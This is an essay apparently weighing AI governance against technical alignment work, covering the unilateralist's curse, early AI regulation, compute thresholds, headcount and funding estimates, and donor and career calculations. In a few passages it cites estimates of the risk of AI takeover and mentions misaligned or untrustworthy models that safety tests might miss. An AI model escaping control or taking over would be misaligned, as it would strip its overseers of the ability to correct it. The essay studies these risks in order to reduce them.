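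On the EA Forum, tlevin argued that radical proposals on AI can similarly make the people who propose them, and their allies, look unreasonable to policymakers, who have little time and rely on signals of credibility. The more effective groups in Washington seemed to look for small wins that were good in themselves and left less to ask for later. Broi had the opposite worry, that small wins weaken the demand for large ones. A commenter replied to tlevin that an extreme first demand can pull a negotiation towards it, and that some research finds a "radical flank effect", in which radical activists increase public support for moderate demands. Both tlevin and the commenter admitted that the evidence was thin. The effect also requires moderates who are making their own demands, and there are none when someone makes the first proposal in an empty area.

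Early choices can be hard to undo. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Many people still think this is its main advice, despite several corrections. Laws are harder to withdraw than advice, because repealing a law usually takes the same votes and signatures as passing it.

An issue can also become attached to one political party. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, reports a fear inside AI companies that people will come to see warnings about catastrophe as opposition to President Trump. This would make it harder to pass laws on the issue in the US Senate, where most bills need votes from both parties.

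Warning the public that a technology could serve as a weapon can also alert people who would like to use it as one. Newcomers often don't know which details are sensitive. Advocates for rules on AI and biological weapons face this problem because their most persuasive evidence may also be the least safe to publish.

Finally, a proposal with little chance of passing can still provoke the companies it threatens. They may then hire lobbyists and fund campaigns that outlast the proposal.

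### The unilateralist's curse

These mistakes become more likely as more groups are able to make them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several agents who all want to do good and can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with an independent error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for everyone. If the action is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has a chance p of misjudging it, then

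chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nobody in the model is selfish or unusually optimistic on average. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, where there were almost none. One grazier, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

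An area may be empty because others looked at it and judged that entering would do harm. Suppose a graduate finds that nobody is campaigning for a particular AI rule. She starts out thinking a campaign is as likely to be harmful as not, and she judges such questions correctly 90% of the time. After concluding that a campaign would not be harmful, she puts the chance that it would be at 10%. Nine other groups are equally good judges, and each would have started a campaign if it had considered the idea and reached the same conclusion. The more likely they are to have considered it, the more their inaction should worry her.

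| Chance that each other group has considered the campaign | Her revised chance that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 94% |

In a very young field, most groups have never thought about a given policy idea, so their absence is only weak evidence that they considered it and decided against it. A newcomer can also ask them, which is better than guessing.

The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block an action. If ten groups must all sign a statement, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a good statement harmful, the statement has a 65% chance of failing. Bostrom and colleagues give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. Passing a law takes many people's consent, so legislation is more prone to this error. The original curse applies to things a small group can do alone, such as giving an interview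 or publishing a draft bill.

### When the curse fails

The 65% figure assumes that the groups ignore what they could infer from one another's silence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, models agents who take this into account. Each reasons that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that nobody else acting would be evidence against acting. Suppose 15 scientists each have a 75% chance of correctly judging whether a paper would do harm. If they follow their own judgement, someone publishes a harmful paper 99% of the time. If they reason strategically, a scientist who thinks the paper is good publishes it about 15% of the time. The post's formulas then give a 43% chance that a harmful paper is published and an 18% chance that a good one isn't. A majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time.

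Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people reason this carefully, although the post cites evidence that companies bidding in federal auctions do something similar. The curse is also milder if others can undo the action or if groups make the same errors. If ten organisations share funders and read the same papers, they may amount to only two independent judges, which lowers the chance of a harmful act from 65% to 19%. But because these organisations tend to make the same mistakes, consulting one another also helps them less.

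A more basic objection is that lone action has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved of leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence.

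How much agreement to require depends on whether it is worse to let a harmful act go ahead or to block a good one. The next table shows how often an act goes ahead when at least a given number of the ten groups must favour it. Each group has a 10% chance of favouring the harmful act and a 20% chance of favouring a good act whose value few people can see.

| Groups that must favour the act | Harmful act goes ahead | Good but unpopular act goes ahead |
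|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 89% |
| 2 | 26% | 62% |
| 3 | 7% | 32% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.6% |

Requiring a group to get one other group's support before it acts prevents more than half of the harmful acts and still allows most of the good ones. A majority requirement prevents nearly all acts, good or harmful, so it makes sense only if the harm would be very large.

### Policy fellows and the attacks on their funders

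In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from present harms such as bias. She also worried that licensing would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had ties. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

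Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that rules on the most advanced models would burden rich companies most. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) repeated the story in Fortune and described the influence as covert. 80,000 Hours warns of this pattern, in which journalists draw on earlier reporting and first impressions persist.

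Later attacks came from the other direction. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few effective altruist billionaires. In September 2026 Fox News linked the push for AI regulation to Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy (Mizell, *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*). The same month the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets such attacks as an effort to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to legislation.

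The critics in 2023 feared that the network would help the largest AI companies, while Sacks wanted to free the industry from regulation, so no choice of policies could have satisfied both. But both complained about hidden influence, and the funders could easily have addressed this by disclosing more from the start.

It is unclear how much damage the attacks did. Forlini reports that public worry grew during the 2026 campaign against effective altruism, and that 63% of Americans in one poll saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Horizon still places most of its alumni in policy jobs. But the attacks may matter more to Republican officials than to the public. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the group began the project in July 2026 to win conservative support for AI safeguards. Part of that spending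 may be needed to counter an early association with the left, although any national campaign would need to spend something on conservatives.

The fellowships also had benefits. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress lacked staff who understood technology. Zwetsloot argued that offices need such people partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists.

### Early compute thresholds

Most of the first rules for advanced AI covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's 2023 executive order and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act.

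Critics can point out that computation is only a proxy for danger and that a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's computation threshold and 81 would exceed the US threshold by the end of 2028, with the number added each year also rising. Regulators could then spend their time on models no longer near the frontier. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says controls can become too loose as well as too strict, and recommends reviewing them at least once a year.

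Defenders of thresholds reply that lawmakers needed something they could measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect because most risks vary continuously, but accepts that rules must compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can observe. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that many criticisms are reasonable, but says thresholds make it easy to identify models for a closer look.

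The thresholds have proved fairly easy to change. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law. The general approach may be harder to replace. The American rules on chip exports that followed Biden's order also used 10²⁶, and once several governments use the same measure, a better one has to replace it in all of them.

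### The delay of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is a better test of premature regulation because lawmakers changed it before much of it took effect. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting CVs or assessing loan applications, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the original start date. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

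The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay to the EU's AI Act gives officials more time to write the standards and guidelines companies need to comply. This supports the view that the EU legislated too early, since it set a date for duties that nobody had yet defined. But experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the delay, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Officials also might not write the standards without a deadline.

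The revision also shows that a poor early rule need not last. It took about seven months, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that it left the Act's structure in place. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the revision also banned some further uses of AI and expanded the EU AI Office's enforcement role. Someone worried about catastrophic risk may have lost little, because the delayed rules mostly concern other dangers.

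### Opposition that would have come anyway

Early advocates are responsible only for the opposition they add. In the earlier contest, supporters spend 20 and opponents spend 80, so supporters have a 20% chance of winning. If opponents would have spent 70 anyway, the early advocates lowered that chance only from 22% to 20%. If opponents would have spent 20, the advocates lowered it from 50% to 20%.

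Most of the evidence suggests that much of the opposition would have arisen anyway. Campaign Legal Center finds that AI donors are following the recent example of the cryptocurrency industry and the much older example of oil and drug companies. Those industries resisted regulation without provocation from effective altruists. In 2026 Sacks and industry leaders persuaded Trump to weaken a plan for 90-day reviews of new models by arguing that three months was too long in a race with China. Companies had reason to make that argument no matter who first proposed the reviews. In Europe, the changes to the AI Act were part of a series of ten packages that also simplified rules on agriculture, chemicals and cars, according to EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*.

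Early advocates probably affected the form of the opposition more than its size. They gave opponents a small group of donors to name and an unfamiliar philosophy to mock. They may also have started the fight sooner, when the companies were rich and the advocates had few allies.

### The cost of waiting

If careful people stay out of an area, someone else may write its first rules. Sacks helped build Trump's original AI agenda around removing regulatory barriers and treating China as the main threat. In a talk on avoiding accidental harm, Dalton and Vollmer described a "positive lock-in", in which the first person to discuss an idea shapes how others discuss it. Anyone who would do better than the likely alternative therefore has a reason to go first.

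Lawmakers may also lose interest. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the critics of the fellows quoted by Politico, described a sense in Washington that "we get one shot" before Congress stops paying attention. That was too pessimistic, since Congress was still considering AI bills three years later, but a particular opportunity can pass.

Suppose a group that enters now has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 15 units of harm, so the expected value is 3 units. A year of preparation would cut the chance of harm to 5% and raise the expected value to 5.25 units. Waiting is better unless the chance of losing the opportunity during that year exceeds 43%. If losing it means that somebody else passes a rule that does 4 units of harm, the threshold falls to 24%.

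80,000 Hours worries that its warnings will discourage good projects, because the people most likely to heed them are already cautious. If so, general advice to be careful could result in the least careful people acting first.

### Consultation, reversible rules and pilots

Consulting others is the easiest safeguard, and it works before any damage is done. 80,000 Hours advises dropping a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people still expect it to do significant harm. Merely finding the project useless doesn't count, since people will say that about almost any new idea. American microbiologists went further in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until scientists could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next February. The pause held, perhaps because the researchers were easy to identify and the wait was short. A similar pause in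 AI lobbying would be harder to arrange, because nobody could assemble everyone able to lobby a senator.

Reversible rules help when consultation fails, but opponents can use a review to get a good rule repealed. Suppose a good rule does 5 units of good a year and a bad one does 10 units of harm a year, each for ten years, and there is a 30% chance that a new rule is bad. A permanent rule is worth an expected 5 units. A review after one year that repeals every bad rule and keeps every good one raises this to 32. The review is still better than a permanent rule unless it also repeals more than 86% of good rules. If there is only a 10% chance that the rule is bad, that limit falls to 22%. Review clauses therefore suit experimental rules best, and advocates who are confident in a rule have reason to resist them.

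A small pilot shows whether a rule is practical. For example, a regulator could try a new safety test on two volunteer companies to learn what it costs and whether the results are clear. The regulator would learn little about whether the test prevents catastrophes, because they are too rare to appear in a pilot. Advocates also can't easily pilot the first impression they make on the public. They can privately show a draft to a few legislative staff from both parties before releasing it, but that is closer to consultation than to a pilot.

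### Whether alignment research carries similar risks

Safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Safety researchers contributed a good deal to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the method also helped companies turn language models into popular products. Chen and colleagues built automated researchers to look for training methods that raise a safety score, but a company could use similar agents to raise a capability score.

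In an older case from physics, Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering Britain's atomic bomb project by doing so. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

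Whether a piece of alignment research does net harm depends on how much it shortens the time left to prepare for dangerous systems. Suppose a method cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points but brings those systems a week closer. If a week of preparation would cut the risk by 0.02 points, the method does five times as much good as harm. If a week would cut it by 0.1 points, the good and harm are equal. Both effects are smaller if a company would soon have found the method anyway, which is likely for anything that makes products more useful.

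The unilateralist's curse also applies to publication. If ten teams discover the same risky method, one optimistic team is enough to release it, and nobody can undo the release. A mistaken claim about safety is easier to correct because other researchers can repeat the experiment, though by then a company may have released a model based on the claim. Partisan backlash seems a smaller danger because few voters follow technical papers. Alignment researchers therefore have most to gain from checking a method before they publish it. For instance, they could ask colleagues outside the company that would profit from the method whether it would help more with building stronger models than with controlling them.

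## Comparing AI governance with technical alignment

By headcount alone, AI governance and technical alignment are almost equally neglected. In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff on technical research and 500 on other work, mostly policy, governance and advocacy. If importance and tractability are equal, a newcomer would do 1.2 times as much good in governance as in technical alignment, a difference of only 0.16 points on 80,000 Hours' scale.

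Neglectedness favored governance more clearly in 2022, when McAleese estimated that there were 300 technical staff and 100 others. Someone who began training for governance then because the field was a third the size of alignment would have seen most of that advantage disappear within three years. McAleese estimates that the number of technical staff is growing by about 21% a year and the number of others by 30%. At those rates, governance would become the larger field in early 2028. Some of the apparent growth may come from broader lists, but none of these ratios has lasted nearly as long as a career.

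### What the counts leave out

McAleese counted people at organisations known for AI safety, so his count misses many researchers elsewhere. It included 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He listed ten at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there replied that the group had about 18. Of the safety papers that two leading machine learning conferences accepted in 2026, only about 16% had a confirmed link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. That share is a lower bound, but it suggests much of the work happens in ordinary university departments.

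Company staff are hard to count from outside. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

The governance figure overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on governing the most powerful systems. The list also omits universities where many social scientists study AI policy. Some institutions belong to both fields, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which is listed with 50 technical staff and 25 in governance.

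Corrections like these can change which field the heuristic favours. If company and academic researchers double the technical count, and a quarter of the governance staff work on other topics, alignment has 3.2 times as many people as governance. If the technical count is right but the governance count omits 500 academics and officials, alignment has 0.6 times as many, and the heuristic favours alignment.

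Grant totals don't show which area is more neglected either. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field built from 323 documented events, found $24.6 million in grants for technical safety in 2023 and $18.4 million for governance, which had received $0.4 million in 2018. The 2023 ratio is 1.3, close to the ratio for staff. But grant records miss most of what companies and universities spend. The same history found only about $1 million in itemised grants for interpretability, although researchers posted 657 papers on it in 2025.

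Tests of dangerous capabilities are even harder to classify, because the work is technical but regulators are among its main users. *A genealogy of AI safety* records $96.7 million for them, nearly all from 2024 and 2025 and much of it for government institutes. Moving that money from technical alignment to governance, or the reverse, would change the comparison by far more than the gap between the two fields in 2023.

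Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has newer funding estimates for 13 funders, which add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, although it counts some money twice. It doesn't divide the totals between governance and alignment, so the most recent direct comparison is from a year when the whole field was far smaller.

### What each mechanism favours

Because the ratio is so close to one, the choice between the fields depends on the factors the ratio doesn't include. The table applies the mechanisms from earlier sections to the two fields as they stood in late 2026.

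| Mechanism | Field it favours | Strength of the evidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the returns curve | Governance, slightly | Weak: the counts differ by less than their likely errors | A full count of academics and officials who work on AI policy |
| Effect on later entrants | Governance | Weak: no training programme has published a comparison group | Too few experienced people to supervise new policy staff |
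| Effect on other people's spending | Governance | Weak: no estimate exists for either field | Companies paying for required tests by cutting their own alignment research |
| Scarcest input | Alignment for donors, governance for people with political skills | Moderate: research groups can buy computing power quickly, and nobody can buy trust | Companies refusing outside researchers access to their models |
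| Thresholds | Governance, if a good law is close to passing | Moderate that thresholds exist, weak on where they are | A count of votes that shows the law is far from passing |
| Chance of harm | Alignment, slightly | Weak: mostly cases from other fields | Research that mainly makes models more capable |

Governance comes out ahead in most rows, but the rows shouldn't count equally, because a threshold can change the value of a dollar a thousandfold, while the headcounts change it by a fifth.

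For later entrants, the two fields differ mainly in training. Technical safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three or four for every technical worker McAleese counted. Governance fellowships probably produce several hundred, or about one for every existing worker. One contributor to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, blamed a lack of advanced courses for the small number of technical people who move into governance. An extra place on a governance programme may therefore add more to the field than one on a technical programme, whose graduates already compete for limited mentors and jobs. This would change if policy groups also ran short of mentors.

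Political events in 2026 make the row on other people's spending slightly more favourable to governance than one would have expected a year earlier. Advocates had reason to fear that the industry would respond to each dollar they spent with several of its own. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the industry's main election network had received no new donations in the third quarter, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million gift after a backlash from staff. Hashim and Irwin think the network's founders underestimated how much money supporters of AI safety would spend against them. If so, the industry's campaign drew money into governance, and some of that money may disappear if the network does.

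The threshold row depends on how long public attention lasts. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of interest, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, and the number had been doubling roughly every five and a half months. Forty members is only about 7% of Congress, and a member who discusses the danger may not vote for any particular bill.

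### A calculation that favours governance

A donor has $10 million and wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe as much as possible. A federal bill that requires safety tests has a sponsor and is a few votes short, and the donor could pay for more people to work on it. The donor assumes that:

- the law would cut the risk by 1 percentage point;
- the gift would raise its chance of passing by 2 percentage points;
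- opponents' response would cancel a quarter of that rise;
- the expected harm from a political backlash is 0.002 points of risk.

governance gain = 1 × 0.02 × 0.75 − 0.002 = 0.013 points

The alternative is to spread the money across technical alignment. The donor assumes that the field spends $1 billion a year, that returns are logarithmic, and that doubling the field's effort would cut the risk by 1 point if companies used all the results. A 1% increase in effort is 0.0144 of a doubling. The donor also assumes that companies adopt half of what researchers find, and that the research does 0.001 points of expected harm by speeding up AI development.

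alignment gain = 1 × 0.0144 × 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.0062 points

The $10 million gift does about twice as much good in governance as in technical alignment if it raises the bill's chance of passing by 2 percentage points. The result depends on how close the bill is to passing. If the gift raises that chance by less than 1.1 points, alignment is the better choice.

### A calculation that favours alignment

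Now no bill is close. The policy group that wants the $10 million is new, and its staff have few contacts in Congress, so the gift raises the chance of the same law by only half a point. With the other governance assumptions unchanged:

governance gain = 1 × 0.005 × 0.75 − 0.002 = 0.0018 points

On the alignment side, the donor has found a group with 20 experienced research leads and too little computing power. Its work would cut the risk by 0.05 points a year if companies adopted all of it. The gift would double the group's computing power for a year. In Greenblatt's model of AI research, which may fit alignment only loosely, doubling computing power alone raises output by 37%. As before, companies adopt half of the results, and the expected harm is 0.001 points.

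alignment gain = 0.05 × 0.37 × 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.0082 points

Alignment now comes out ahead by almost five to one. Much of that lead comes from the group's people, whom the donor didn't have to recruit. But governance comes out ahead if companies adopt less than about 15% of what the group finds. A donor who funds research on controlling untrustworthy models, which brings companies little revenue, has more reason to worry about this than one who funds research on making models follow instructions.

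Nobody knows most of these inputs to within a factor of ten, so neither calculation estimates the real value of a gift. They are more useful for identifying what a donor should find out: how close the bill is to passing, and which companies have used the research group's earlier work.

### Why each field needs the other

Both calculations assume that companies adopt a fixed share of research, although governance can raise that share by requiring companies to run excellent tests that would otherwise do little. They also assume that the law's value is fixed, although a law does little if the tests it requires miss dangerous behaviour.

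Ratings by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, illustrate both limits. Anthropic had the highest score, 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of its rivals would have scored 59%. Every company could reach 59% with existing ideas if it had a reason to adopt them. Going beyond that takes practices that no company yet uses, and some of those will need research.

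An international agreement to slow AI development would need technology to verify that each country complied. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser includes this technology among dozens of projects that somebody still needs to start. Engineers would have to build it, but its value would come almost entirely from a treaty.

A small model shows how this affects the best way to divide money. Let A be the share of a budget that goes to alignment and G the share that goes to governance, so that A + G = 1. Let a and g be the good each does alone, and let c measure how much each adds to the other:

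total good = aA + gG + cAG

If c is zero, all the money should go to whichever field does more good alone. Otherwise the best share for alignment is

A = 1/2 + (a − g)/(2c)

as long as this falls between 0 and 1. The money should go to both fields whenever c is larger than the gap between a and g. The table uses a = 1 and g = 1.2, so governance does 20% more good alone.

| Strength of the link, c | Best share for alignment | Best share for governance |
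|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |

When c is 1, the 40–60 split does 1.36 units of good, compared with 1.2 if governance gets everything and 1 if alignment does. The gain from splitting is fairly modest here because each field does a good deal alone. If neither could do anything without the other, giving everything to one would achieve nothing.

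A donor who can't change the overall balance should give everything to whichever field has less than its share under the best overall split, rather than divide the gift in the same proportions. If alignment already has 55% of the money, close to its share of the staff in McAleese's count, the next dollar does about 20% more good in governance. But if governance already has 80% of the money, the next dollar does 1.8 units of good in alignment and 1.4 in governance, even though governance does more good alone.

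AI governance and technical alignment don't always depend on each other. A rule that makes companies report serious incidents needs no advance in alignment, and companies will adopt a cheap alignment method without a law if it improves their products. Some dangers also need rules however well alignment goes, since a perfectly obedient model could still help a terrorist. The two fields are most closely linked in mandatory tests and international agreements.

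### Published arguments for each field

In a February 2026 survey, leaders in AI safety ranked advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. The published arguments for this view rely on different mechanisms. Dickens chose policy advocacy in 2025 mainly because it was more neglected, so his case relies on diminishing returns and is sensitive to estimates of each field's size. Green-Lowe's 2025 argument for moving researchers into advocacy depends on a threshold and on a shortage of one kind of worker, so it would still hold if the two fields were the same size.

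Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, has estimated how much political commitment could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He put the risk at about 45% if the world carries on roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. He estimated that a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown would lower it to about 19%, revised up from 7%.

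With stakes this large, even a remote chance of success is valuable. If $10 million raised the chance of such an agreement by 0.1 percentage points, it would cut the risk by 0.026 points, twice the gain from the bill in the first calculation. But Greenblatt estimated the value of reaching the agreement, not whether $10 million would make it more likely. His figures also leave a 19% risk even if politics goes about as well as anyone could hope, and reducing that risk is largely a task for alignment research.

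Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris used to think that preventing misaligned AI would take some brilliant insight. He now thinks companies could remove much of the problem with about 40 known measures, none of which seems especially hard, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many they will carry out. On this view, more research mostly adds to a list that companies are already ignoring. The argument is weaker for AI systems far more capable than people, because the 40 measures may not work on them.

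That gap is the subject of *PSA*, a short post from June 2026 by Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett. They pointed out that almost nobody works directly on how to align superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human). They were correcting a common assumption and took no position on whether more people should do this work. A donor could still use their observation to argue for funding alignment because it is neglected. A commenter who defined direct alignment work more broadly, to include methods for supervising models and understanding how they generalise, thought a few hundred people were doing it. Under the narrower definition, the donor would also have to show that the problem accounts for a large share of the risk and that people know how to make progress on it. Bowkis and colleagues make part of that case by arguing that the hardest alignment tasks will also be difficult to hand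 over to AI.

Coefficient Giving makes a more practical case for acting quickly. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than the same amount in two years. It has encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, and is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. The argument depends on inputs being scarce and on preparing the field for later money. It is more convincing for computing power than for salaries, since part of any pay rise goes to people who would have done the work anyway. It also applies to governance groups, which take even longer to build. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

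### A large funder

A funder that can spend $100 million a year should usually support both fields, because it can affect the balance between them and use work in each to support the other. For example, it could pay engineers to develop a test while paying policy staff to learn what a regulator would need before requiring one. It can also fund a campaign for several years, which makes the campaign less likely to stop just short of a threshold.

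A funder choosing between the two fields will find it most useful to ask where progress in one depends on progress in the other. If companies haven't adopted known safety measures, that is a reason to put the next grant into governance, while agreements that nobody could verify are a reason to fund engineering. There are examples of both in late 2026, but unused safety measures are easier to find than cases where legislators have agreed to a treaty and lack only the technology to verify it.

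Large funders also have to protect the independence of the policy work they pay for. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures now donate shares from their investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that they have no financial interest in companies that AI policy would affect. This costs a funder some money but makes its grantees harder for critics to dismiss.

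### A small donor

Someone with $5,000 or $50,000 to give can't change the balance between the fields and should look for work that large funders leave out. More of that work seems to be in governance. For example, individuals can legally fund election campaigns, which American charitable foundations can't do. A policy group that needs a wider range of donors may also gain much more from a small donor's gift than from the same amount from its main funder.

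Small grants for policy work have also become harder to get from one traditional source, the Long-Term Future Fund. Manifund reports that the fund closed in August 2026 and that its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent projects. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, covers both governance and technical work and accepts public donations, but had published none of its grants by November. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, almost all in 2026. Small technical projects can apply there, so a donor who funds one may only be replacing money BlueDot would have given.

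Donors who know a researcher's work well are an exception. They can fund someone whom busy grantmakers may not reach for months, and this advantage easily outweighs a general preference for governance. They can also give through Manifund, where proposals and donations are public, although Manifund benefits when donors use its platform. Many larger funds aren't open to them. Longview Philanthropy's private funds, for example, are for donors who give more than $100,000.

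### A person choosing a career

For most people, personal fit matters more than any difference between the fields. A headcount ratio of 1.2 is very small compared with the tenfold differences in performance that 80,000 Hours considers common. Someone who would be an outstanding technical researcher but a mediocre policy adviser should choose alignment, even if the average newcomer does more good in governance.

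For someone equally suited to both fields, the better choice depends on experience. Senior researchers are scarce in alignment, and the thousands of people who finish fellowships each year make them more valuable as mentors. A recent graduate with technical training is in a weaker position there, competing with other graduates and with AI agents. The same graduate could stand out in a legislative office or at a regulator, where few people can judge whether a safety test measures what it is supposed to.

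Governance jobs often require a move to Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. Calculations of impact don't capture these requirements, but someone who can't meet them may have few suitable jobs to apply for, however neglected the field is.

People can also test their fit before choosing. According to Manifund, BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, and takes 12 days on average to decide. A machine learning engineer could spend three months helping a policy group assess the tests in a bill, then three months on an alignment project. Technical skills from the alignment project would be more useful in government than political contacts would be in a research group. Someone still undecided therefore has some reason to start with technical work, unless they expect the most important laws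 to pass within the next year or two.
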